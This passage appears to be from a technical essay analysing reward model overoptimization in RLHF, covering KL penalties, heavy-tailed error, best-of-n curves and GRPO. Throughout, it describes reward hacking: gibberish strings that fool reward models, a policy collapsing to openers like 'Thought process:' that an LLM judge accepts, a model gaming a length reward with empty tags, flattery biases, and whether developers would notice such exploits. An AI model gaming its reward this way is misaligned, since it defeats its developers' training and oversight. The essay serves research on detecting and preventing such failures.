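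| Reward model | Outputs | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | |
| | Random tokens | -3.4 | 0% |
| | Attack, first variant | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| | Attack, second variant | 43.8 | 100% |
| Qwen-based | GPT-5's answers | 8.1 | |
| | Random tokens | -7.9 | 1% |
| | Attack, first variant | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| | Attack, second variant | 14.8 | 92.9% |

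The winning outputs were meaningless strings of repeated fragments, including words from several languages, pieces of code and the tokenizer's special tokens. Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't simply overrate all unfamiliar text. When the researchers cut the first variant's outputs from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, their scores from the Llama-based model fell from over 30 to about 7. Below 1,024 tokens the scores were low or negative, so a search limited to short sequences would have missed these patterns.

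### The gap compared with ordinary scores

The study doesn't report how much ordinary scores vary, but *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used the same Llama-based model to score 19,270 responses, five per prompt. The median was 14.6, and the middle 90% of scores ran from -4.6 to 36.0, a range that includes the first variant's average of 33.6. If the scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 12, and the two variants beat GPT-5's answers by 1.3 and 2.1 standard deviations.

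Some of that variation is between prompts, which a policy can't exploit because it doesn't choose its prompts. For a single prompt, the best of the five responses typically scored 17.9 points above the worst, which suggests a standard deviation of about 7.7. The gaps are 2.1 and 3.4 times that standard deviation. These figures are rough because the two studies used different prompts and the five responses came from models of different strengths, so their scores probably vary more than a single model's would.

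The reward model's error is larger than these gaps. If the gibberish should score no higher than random tokens, the model overrates the first variant by 37 points, or almost five standard deviations. But an optimizer responds to the score, and these scores are far below the enormous values that make a KL penalty fail.

### How probable the exploit is

Whether a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed depends on the base policy. Its scores could be light-tailed on outputs from a policy that writes ordinary English, and much heavier-tailed on outputs from one that often produces odd strings of tokens. A very high score matters for the KL theorems only if the base policy's probability of reaching it is not too small.

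Suppose the base policy produces an exploit with probability q, and the exploit scores s points above the average. A policy that uses it a fraction a of the time gains a·s points for about

a · log(a/q) nats.

The table uses s = 16, roughly the first variant's lead over GPT-5's answers. In every row, using the exploit 1% of the time gains 0.16 points and using it every time gains 16.

| Base probability of the exploit | Nats to use it 1% of the time | Nats to use it every time |
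|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 14 |
| 10^-20 | 0.4 | 46 |
| e^-2000 | 20 | 2,000 |

The last row is for a 2,000-token string that averages one nat per token. Repetitive gibberish could be more probable than that, because a language model tends to continue a pattern it has already repeated many times. Many similar strings could also add up to a larger total probability, although the trained policies in the study settled on a narrow set of patterns. Some of the strings might be impossible to produce if the output has to pass through ordinary text.

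The exploit also has to compete with ordinary outputs that score well. Suppose ordinary scores are normal with standard deviation σ, and the exploit scores z standard deviations above their mean. Under exponential tilting, the ratio of the exploit's probability to that of all ordinary outputs together is about

q · e^(zσ/β - σ²/(2β²)).

This is largest when β = σ/z, where it equals q · e^(z²/2). The exploit can overtake ordinary outputs only if its base probability is above about 1 in 9 for z = 2.1, or about 1 in 340 for z = 3.4. If the standard deviation for one prompt is 5 points instead of 7.7, these thresholds become 1 in 185 and 1 in a million. A 2,000-token gibberish string is surely much rarer than that, so the best policy under a KL penalty would get its high scores from ordinary text.

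This argument assumes that ordinary text can keep scoring higher, as a normal distribution implies. If readable answers have a maximum score and gibberish can exceed it, a small enough β will make the gibberish worthwhile. The argument also concerns the best policy, which training may not find.

### A tail that training created

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who artificially stretched the scores in their earlier experiment, also ran a version of the gibberish attack with penalties. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against the same Llama-based reward model, using a KL penalty or a Rényi penalty of order 2 or 4, with β = 1 in every run. Outputs were limited to 512 tokens, and the reward model scored them without the prompts. An older reward model from OpenAssistant also scored the decoded outputs as an outside check.

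The upper tail of the reward grew most under the KL penalty and least under the Rényi penalty of order 4. Under KL, the outside score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Under the Rényi penalties, both scores rose and leveled off. The researchers conclude that exploiting a reward model can create heavy tails even when nobody has altered the scores.

However, they measured the tail of a policy in training, while the theorems concern the tail under the base policy. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a billion under the base policy and training raises it to 1%. The exploit is now easy to find in the policy's outputs and may dominate the upper tail of their scores. Raising its probability from 1% to 100% would take a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the current policy, but the KL penalty is measured from the base policy, and the divergence from there would be 20.7 nats.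 If the developer made the partly trained policy the new reference, only the 4.6 nats would count toward the penalty.

They measured the tail by averaging e^(tU) for various t and comparing the result with its value for a standard normal distribution. This average can be large even without a heavy tail. If 90% of outputs have standard normal scores and the other 10% all score exactly 5, the average at t = 2, after standardizing the scores, is about 17, compared with 7.4 for a standard normal distribution. A policy that uses one exploit some of the time could easily produce such a mixture.

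A few extreme strings may also be isolated peaks with negligible probability under the base policy. Distinguishing them from a heavy tail requires knowing the probabilities of outputs at increasing scores, which neither gibberish experiment provides.

The comparison between penalties is also uneven. Rényi divergence of order 4 is never smaller than KL divergence, so with the same β it gives a penalty at least as strong. The smaller tail might therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

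The outside score is also weak evidence about true value. It comes from a model that scored decoded token strings without the questions, so it can't measure how well a string answers its prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model alongside four newer ones and described it as the only one of the five not near the state of the art.

### Exploits in readable text

Readable exploits usually raise the score less than the most extreme gibberish might, but a base policy is far more likely to produce them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for such exploits by training a policy to score well on one reward model and badly on another. The policy started as an ordinary chat model that wrote ordinary text, and the training exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to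 responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models. A policy trained only for high reward, for three times the optimal duration, succeeded in only about a fifth of cases. Many of its outputs were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary optimization was therefore much less likely to find these weaknesses than a targeted search. The success rates show that bad responses outscored better ones, but not by how much, so they don't measure the tail of the error distribution. The attack stopped working after two rounds of training the reward model on the exploits.

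*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a policy learned an exploit during ordinary training. A language model judge compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The policy collapsed into writing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and its KL divergence surged. On one set of questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and less than 1% for Claude 4.

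A reward of 1 or 0 has no heavy tail, but the policy still learned the exploit because it was easy to reach. Suppose one in a million of the base policy's outputs is just an opener. Producing such outputs every time requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base policy. The reward rises from 0 to 1, which outweighs the KL penalty of 0.14 at β = 0.01 but not the penalty of 1.4 at β = 0.1.

Even more often, reward models overrate certain features of otherwise normal answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and that across all the biases it tested, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. *One Bias After Another* reports that biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in recent reward models, including the Llama-based one that scored the gibberish highly.

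*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measured several such features in the same model by editing one feature of a response and scoring it again. In answers to questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but a language model judge favored the edited version only 16% of the time. Putting three spaces between words raised the score by 0.4 points in one test.

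Before editing, 1.6% of sampled answers about made-up events contained an unsourced quotation from a named official, and none of the sampled answers in the triple-space test had the extra spaces. If invented details were as common as those quotations, and adding them always raised the reward by 2.5 points, the best policy under a KL penalty would use them 17% of the time at β = 1 and 72% at β = 0.5. At either setting, it would almost never use a 16-point exploit with a base probability of e^-2000.

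Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text is too far from what it normally writes. The common biases are a more immediate problem. The danger is that the error depends on true value, because a fixed bonus of 2.5 points goes to worse answers. Such a bonus doesn't give the error a heavy tail.

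## Whether measured overoptimization curves fit heavy-tailed error

We can also check the theorems against experiments that tracked true value, or a stand-in for it, as optimization got stronger. Most later work compares its results with the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of humans. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

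One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the response that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top-scoring response was about tornadoes and had a gold score of -0.34. With 30,000, it was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic like this, but their averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

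### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score was close to

d(α - βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α - β log d) for reinforcement learning.

They measured gold scores in standard deviations from the base policy's average. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes that gain. The coefficients differ between the two methods and across proxies.

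Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws, and the peak score is α²/(4β) = 1. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the peak score.) At 60,000 draws, or 10 nats, the gold score falls to 0.66. It returns to zero at d = 4, which would take 24 million draws, and is negative after that.

The formula for reinforcement learning declines more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at a divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55 nats. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably fails near there.

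"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Optimizing a 6-billion-parameter policy instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

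Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no measurably higher gold score, so the extra proxy score was all error. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

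### Predictions for the gold score

Under best-of-n sampling, the theorems predict different gold curves for different errors.

| Error | Gold score as n grows |
|---|---|
| Independent, normal | Keeps rising |
| Independent, exponential, with a lighter-tailed gold score | Levels off above the start |
| Independent, with a much heavier tail than the gold score | Rises, then returns to the start |
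| Dependent on the gold score | Can do any of these, or fall below the start |

An average gold score that falls below the base policy's is the clearest sign that the error depends on the gold score. If the two are independent, best-of-n selection can't lower the average gold score for any n, however heavy the error's tail is.

A peak followed by a smaller fall is harder to interpret. *Whether or Where?* proves that independent normal errors never make best-of-n sampling worse as n grows, so such errors can't explain the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured. But independent errors with irregular light tails can cause a temporary dip, as in Neyman's example with two levels of noise.

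The prediction is stricter for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, whose gold score never falls as the divergence grows if the error is independent of true value. As long as a best policy exists, independent error doesn't change its true value at a given penalty strength, even if the error is nearly heavy-tailed. If the gold score rises and then falls during reinforcement learning, either the error depends on true value or training doesn't follow the ideal policies.

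The fitted formulas also have the wrong shape for independent heavy-tailed error. They bend downward everywhere, so the gold score falls ever faster after the peak. Under heavy-tailed error, the fall must slow as the score approaches its starting level. The table compares the earlier example, in which V is standard normal and the error has tail x^-3, to a best-of-n formula with nearly the same peak (α = 1.7 and β = 0.6).

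| n | Formula | Independent heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | -0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | -1.6 | 0.04 |

If the proxies had errors like this one, a formula fitted to the first 1,000 draws should have predicted far too low a gold score at 60,000. The formulas did not underpredict in this way, which is evidence against independent heavy-tailed error, at least for proxies whose gold scores peaked early. For a proxy with a late peak, the slowdown could lie beyond 60,000 draws. The formulas also don't prove that gold scores would fall without limit, since real gold scores are bounded.

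### Predictions for the proxy score

The growth of the proxy score provides a separate test, because it depends on the tail of the score's own distribution. If scores are normal, the highest of n grows roughly as √(2 log n) standard deviations, which is nearly linear in d. For a tail of e^(-x^θ), the bound from Zhang and colleagues grows as (log n)^(1/θ), or about d^(2/θ), so a heavier tail (smaller θ) allows faster growth.

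| Tail of the proxy score | Growth with d | Gain at 60,000 draws relative to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | d | 1.3 times |
| Exponential | d² | 1.6 times |
| e^(-√x) | d⁴ | 2.4 times |
| x^-3 | e^(d²/3) | 4.3 times |

Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly in d under both methods. A straight line fit the best-of-n scores poorly because they curved slightly downward, which suggests a tail slightly lighter than a normal distribution's. Heavy tails would have made them curve upward. In the riddle example, going from 100 draws to 30,000 raised the winning proxy score only from 0.90 to 0.95.

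Like the samples of scores from open reward models, the best-of-n curves would miss any much rarer outputs with enormous scores.

### Light tails with dependent error

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would rise in proportion to the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for the gap between α and the slope of the proxy curve. They attribute most of β to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

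Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think error and true value are dependent in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, because independent light-tailed error shouldn't cause overoptimization in the limit and open reward models seem to be light-tailed. Selecting for large errors may activate features in the proxy that make an output worse. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that high-scoring outputs would at least not be worse than average.

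They also suggest that better search methods might find heavy-tailed rewards in open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. In the second case, they say, their first theorem would explain the overoptimization directly.

The second possibility fits the curves poorly. The theorem shows that some policies with almost no divergence have huge proxy scores, but the measured proxy scores grew slowly and only with more divergence. The theorem also doesn't predict the gold score's rise and subsequent fall. Better search might well find extreme scores in either company's models, as the gibberish attacks later did, but ordinary optimization in 2022 showed no sign of reaching them. Dependence explains both the nearly linear proxy scores and the falling gold scores, but it could explain almost any gold curve.

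### Curves without a separate reward model

Humps also appear when there is no reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models directly on human comparisons with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. The gold score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

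This share rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models did best after training on a quarter of the data, then declined. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula with an added constant, fitted about equally well. So we can't tell from the fit which of the two formulas is right, let alone what kind of error is responsible. These methods never sample outputs and score them with a fixed proxy, so the theorems about proxy tails don't directly apply.

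### Newer experiments with reward models

The closest recent replication is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score reached by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, grew almost in proportion to √(log M).

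The paper derives this pattern from a model with normal gold scores and no heavy tails. In addition to the usual limit from the KL divergence, the data limit any policy's gain to √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, where p is the fraction of the compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit exists because the comparisons provide no information about any other response. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it only from 3.8 to 5.2. Gold scores can therefore level off without heavy tails, because the comparisons give the proxy limited information.

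In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a penalty and found that the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. They trained two small policies, from the Qwen and Llama families, against proxies from both families, and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold score. After putting all scores on a common scale, they measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score didn't match. By the end of training, it was 41% to 66%, depending on the policy and proxy. The gold score never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

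A plateau well above the starting score fits several explanations. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which would agree with the earlier finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties.

Other results from the same experiment are evidence that the error depends on quality. With independent normal error, the unmatched share of the proxy's gain would stay constant throughout training. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The proxies also gave about the same score to answers that adopted a user's false suggestion as to answers that didn't, although the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that adopted it, so for this kind of mistake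 the error grows by almost as much as the quality falls.

*Whether or Where?* provides the most direct evidence because it measures true value by whether an answer is correct. It tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score were less often correct than average. With one of these models, accuracy peaked when choosing the higher-scoring of two responses and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when choosing from 32. With three others, accuracy was highest with a single random response, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 lowered it by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

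If these drops below the starting level are not due to chance, the errors must depend on correctness. One of the three models is a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family in which Kwa and colleagues found approximately normal scores on text written by Llama. Those scores weren't for code, but their explanation predicts this combination of approximately normal scores and errors that depend on correctness.

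Yano and colleagues found a likely form of this dependence in a much larger sample of 10,000 responses to each mathematics and programming problem. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. This combination produces a hump even when scores are normally distributed.

A proxy can produce a hump without random noise. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) models the proxy score as a fixed function of the true reward and shows that mistakes about high-reward outputs matter most as the divergence grows. Suppose a proxy ranks all outputs correctly, except that it puts the worst 0.1% above the rest. Best-of-10 sampling would choose one of these bad outputs 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 sampling would choose one 63% of the time.

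*APLOT* (2025) reports that with its own method of training reward models, the gold score rose over the whole range of divergences tested. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which used up to 405 draws, the standard reward model had the highest proxy scores of the three models compared but the lowest gold scores. The way a reward model is trained can therefore change the gold curve greatly, even when the outputs come from the same base policy.

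A rising curve isn't proof of light tails either. In simulations for *Whether or Where?*, the error had a Student's t distribution, whose tail is a power law with an exponent equal to its degrees of freedom. The true value peaked and fell within 512 draws for exponents from 2.5 to 6, but was still rising at 512 for an exponent of 30, although it must eventually return to its starting level. When the error was normal but larger for worse outputs, the true value fell below its starting level in some cases, including one where the proxy ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

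### A measurement that would separate the explanations

Average proxy and gold scores can't show whether the error is heavy-tailed, because other explanations fit them too. A better test would be to draw many outputs from the base policy, score each with both the proxy and gold models, and group the outputs by gold score. If the error is independent of the gold score, its distribution will be the same in every group, and the shape of its upper tail will determine which theorem applies. If the error varies more or tends to be higher in the low-scoring groups, this dependence could explain a falling gold score without heavy tails.

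Calculating the error by subtracting the gold score from the proxy score requires a common unit, because a proxy on the wrong scale would make even independent error look dependent on the gold score. Using the average gold score at each proxy rank avoids this problem. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the average at the top ranks should return to the overall mean. An average that stays below the overall mean as selection strengthens indicates dependence.

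The replication with the 70-billion-parameter gold model has suitable data, with both scores for 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. If the responses are pooled by rank, the top 0.1% contains about 1,000 of them. This would cover the range of most best-of-n experiments, but not outputs that have a one-in-a-billion probability under the base policy and become common after reinforcement learning. To study those, researchers could sample from the trained policy and weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the base policy to its probability under the trained one. The weighted sample would estimate the error's tail under the base policy, but only among the kinds of output that the trained policy produces.

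## What RLHF training reaches, compared with the ideal policy

The theorems about KL penalties compare all possible policies, including some that training may never reach. RLHF starts at the base policy and learns only from the outputs it samples along the way.

### Learning from sampled outputs

RLHF often uses a policy-gradient method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy samples responses, receives a reward that combines the reward model's score with a KL penalty, and updates. The update makes a sampled response, or rollout, more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. A response that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the update.

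An output with a probability of one in a billion will appear 0.01 times on average in ten million rollouts from the base policy, so there is a 99% chance that it never appears. If it doesn't appear, its reward has no effect on training, however large. The table applies this calculation to scores with the Pareto tail x^-3 and to the policies from Theorem 1 that raise the average score by about 15.

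| Scores the policy makes more common | KL divergence of the policy | Expected number in ten million base rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Above 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10^-11 |

The policies with the least divergence are the hardest to find, because they rely on the rarest outputs.

Training can still reach a rare output through intermediate steps. Suppose an exploit combines three independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 chance under the base policy. If each choice raises the score by itself, training can find the first within a few thousand rollouts, make it common, then do the same for the second and third. If only the full combination raises the score, finding it takes a billion rollouts on average. The network might also generalize. After learning that a little flattery raises the score, it may produce much stronger flattery than any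 it has sampled.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a lower bound on how many outputs any algorithm must sample to find the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. For rewards between 0 and R and a simple class of policies, the worst-case number is at least about the smaller of e^(R/β) and the largest factor by which the best policy raises any output's probability. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce how many outputs need a score, but not how many the algorithm must sample. Since the bound is worst-case, training may need fewer samples on problems where each step toward an exploit increases the reward.

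### Quality, frequency and severity

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that many policies score highly, and that the one that emerges depends on how training proceeds. They worry more about training with a fixed divergence than with a fixed β. They also note that very high proxy scores could lower true value if value and error draw on the same limited resources.

Their toy model fixes the divergence and trades off quality against the frequency and severity of exploits. We can test it with specific numbers. Suppose quality is standard normal under the base policy, so raising its average to v takes v²/2 nats of divergence. Suppose also that exploits are outputs with errors above 1,000, and that these outputs have a base probability of one in a billion and an average error of 1,500.

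Suppose a policy uses 5 nats to raise average quality by 3.2 and another 5 nats to produce exploits in 27% of its outputs. If the developer allows only 5 nats in total, dropping the quality gain lowers the average score by 3.2, while dropping the exploits lowers it by about 400. The policy with the highest score therefore loses nearly all of the quality gain, as the toy model predicts.

| Exploits available | Frequency in the best policy at 5 nats | Average quality |
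|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.2 |
| Errors above 10 | 78% | 0.60 |
| Errors above 100 | 41% | 0.09 |
| Errors above 1,000 | 27% | 0.013 |

Errors above 100 appear about ten times in ten million base rollouts, so the failure can come from outputs that training could find. The errors must be large, however. If the only exploit scored 5 points above average and had a base probability of one in a billion, the best policy would keep an average quality of 3.1 and use the exploit in only 0.6% of its outputs.

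As with the capped Pareto error, the result depends on holding the divergence fixed. Exploits increase the divergence, so the developer's software raises β to bring it back down, and the higher β lowers quality.

The toy model describes where optimization ends, but not how it gets there. Suppose training follows the gradient of the average score with respect to average quality and the log-odds of an exploit. The gradient for quality is 1. The gradient for exploits is roughly their frequency times their score, and it starts at 0.0000015 for errors above 1,000. Training would raise quality first and might stop before the exploits became noticeable. If they reached a frequency of 10%, their gradient would be about 135, and quality would soon fall. For errors above 10, the gradient starts at 0.015, so training would probably find these milder exploits much sooner. Even a long rise in quality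 would therefore give a developer little assurance that it would stay high.

### Would the developers notice?

Thomas and Kwa originally wrote that it could be impossible to tell one of these policies from the base policy by watching its outputs, because the two behave identically most of the time. A critic objected that a policy has to sample some of the extreme outputs during training to learn them, and that if such rare outputs have rewards large enough to change the policy, they should be easy to spot as outliers. Thomas and Kwa accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

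The objection is strong for heavy-tailed rewards. With the Pareto tail, the average score of a batch of 1,000 rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.03. A single score of 1,000 would raise that average by 1, or more than 30 standard deviations, so it would show up even in a plot of average reward. The objection is weaker for exploits that earn ordinary high scores. When the language model judge studied by Zhao and colleagues accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer, the reward was 1, the same as for a real solution.

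Noticing an exploit doesn't always solve the problem either. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a model learned to earn its reward while leaving the space for its reasoning empty. The researchers added a reward for length, and the model began adding extra empty tags to collect it.

The reply to the objection was that stronger optimizers in the future might produce models that pursue the reward well even in situations they never encountered in training. Training might also become harder to inspect, for example if an agent learned from situations it simulated internally, leaving no record of rollouts. The critic had considered a related possibility, in which a model works out the reward function and produces extreme outputs without having practiced them, but called it much more specific and speculative. A policy could learn ordinary exploits without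 any of this, but would need it to learn extreme ones unnoticed.

### How developers apply the KL penalty

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models, because there are too many possible texts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual substitute. For each token y_t in a sampled text, the penalty is about

β · (log π(y_t | earlier tokens) - log π₀(y_t | earlier tokens)),

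and the reward model's score arrives at the end. Adding up the log ratios in each text and averaging over a batch gives an estimate of the divergence.

A small sample can miss most of the divergence. The policy in the first table that favors scores above 1,000 produces them 1% of the time. Each of these outputs has a log ratio of 16, and every other output has a log ratio of -0.01. A batch of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no scores above 1,000, and its estimated divergence would then be -0.01 nats instead of the true 0.15.

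Developers also clip extreme log ratios to keep training stable. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) show that a lower clipping threshold reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, an error that more data doesn't remove. The change matters for very improbable exploits. At β = 0.1, a gibberish string with a base probability of e^-2000 would incur a penalty of 200 without clipping. If the log ratio is clipped at 20, the penalty is only 2, far less than a 16-point gain. The exact penalty would keep the ideal policy away from such a string, but the clipped one might not, although training would still have to find the string.

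Some implementations don't optimize the intended penalty at all. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of including it. Putting the log ratio in the reward, as in the formula above, gives the right gradient on average. Putting it directly in the training loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty adds noise but no pull toward the base policy. GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss, and its gradient at each token is that of KL(π₀‖π), the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

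In experiments on mathematics problems, training with GRPO's version was stable but gave worse results than training with the log ratio in the reward. For one model at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement in accuracy from the correct gradient was 6% on similar problems and 19% on unfamiliar science questions. The reward was based on checking final answers, so these results don't show which version better resists a flawed reward model.

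The swapped divergence is a poor defense against rare exploits. It averages over the base policy's outputs, so it penalizes a policy for abandoning those outputs but hardly at all for adopting new ones. If a policy uses an exploit half the time, the usual KL divergence is 9.7 nats when the exploit's base probability is one in a billion and 20 nats when it is 10^-18. The swapped divergence is 0.69 nats in both cases. If a developer penalized this divergence over whole outputs and used raw, unbounded scores, there would be no best policy, even if the scores were normally distributed. A policy could score above any threshold t half the time while adding only 0.69 nats, so raising t would always eventually give a better policy.

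### Comparing trained policies with exponential tilting

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the policies at which GRPO can settle, ignoring a limit it places on each update. They satisfy

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 - A(y)/β),

where A(y) is how far an output's normalized reward exceeds the policy's average. Exponential tilting would instead multiply π₀(y) by a constant times e^(U(y)/β).

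The difference is large for rare outputs. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. With large groups of samples, GRPO's settled policy gives the higher-reward answer at least 1/(1 + β²) of the time, however small its nonzero probability under the base policy. At β = 0.04, a common default, that is 99.8%. If the answer's base probability was 10^-20, exponential tilting at the same β would produce it less than one time in a billion. GRPO's ideal policy would therefore exploit errors that a true KL penalty would keep the policy from exploiting. A real training run would almost certainly never sample such an answer, so limited sampling protects the developer more than the penalty does in this case.

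Even with the right gradient, a language model can only approximate the tilted policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the ideal solution treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update for one prompt affects others. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that several ways of fitting a policy to the ideal one agree when the policy is unrestricted, but give different results when the class of models is restricted.

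Developers could check how close a trained policy comes. Under exact exponential tilting,

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = U(y)/β - log Z,

so for a single prompt, a plot of each output's log ratio against its score would be a straight line with slope 1/β. Outputs far above the line would be ones that training had made too common for their score. They would also show whether easily learned outputs are better or worse than others with the same score, which the theorems can't determine. The plot would say nothing about outputs too rare to sample.

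### Training without a KL penalty

Several large reasoning models were trained in 2025 without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, so keeping a copy of the base model wasn't worth the computation. *Olmo 3* (2025) also removed the penalty and reports no resulting overoptimization or instability. In an experiment for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with β = 0.001 pulled a partly trained policy back toward the base policy, and the trained policy's mathematics score stopped improving.

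Other teams kept the penalty, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists successful models trained with and without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence and varies the penalty by subject, with a weak one or none for mathematics. In the visual-spatial experiments, training easily collapsed without a penalty, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a more recent one. This lets the policy keep improving, but the penalty no longer discourages exploits that are already common in the new reference policy.

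Many of these runs rewarded correct answers instead of using a learned reward model. DAPO, for example, gives 1 for a correct answer and -1 for anything else, so its reward has no heavy tail. Their success without a penalty is weak evidence about what would happen with a learned, unbounded reward.

Without a KL term, the objective is just the average reward and, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it makes no reference to the base model. The base policy still affects the result through the outputs it samples first. In an idealized form of training, each update multiplies every output's probability by e^(ηU), for a small step size η, and rescales the total to 1. After k updates, the policy is proportional to

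π₀(y) · e^(kηU(y)).

After k exact updates with step size η, the policy is the best one under a KL penalty with β = 1/(kη). Stopping after 100 updates with η = 0.01 is equivalent to using β = 1, and each further update lowers the equivalent β. The theorem about independent, light-tailed errors therefore applies to this training too, and true value grows with the number of updates. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the average score becomes infinite after the first exact update, so in practice the result depends on which extreme outputs the policy happens to sample. Real policy-gradient updates also change rare outputs more slowly than exact updates do.

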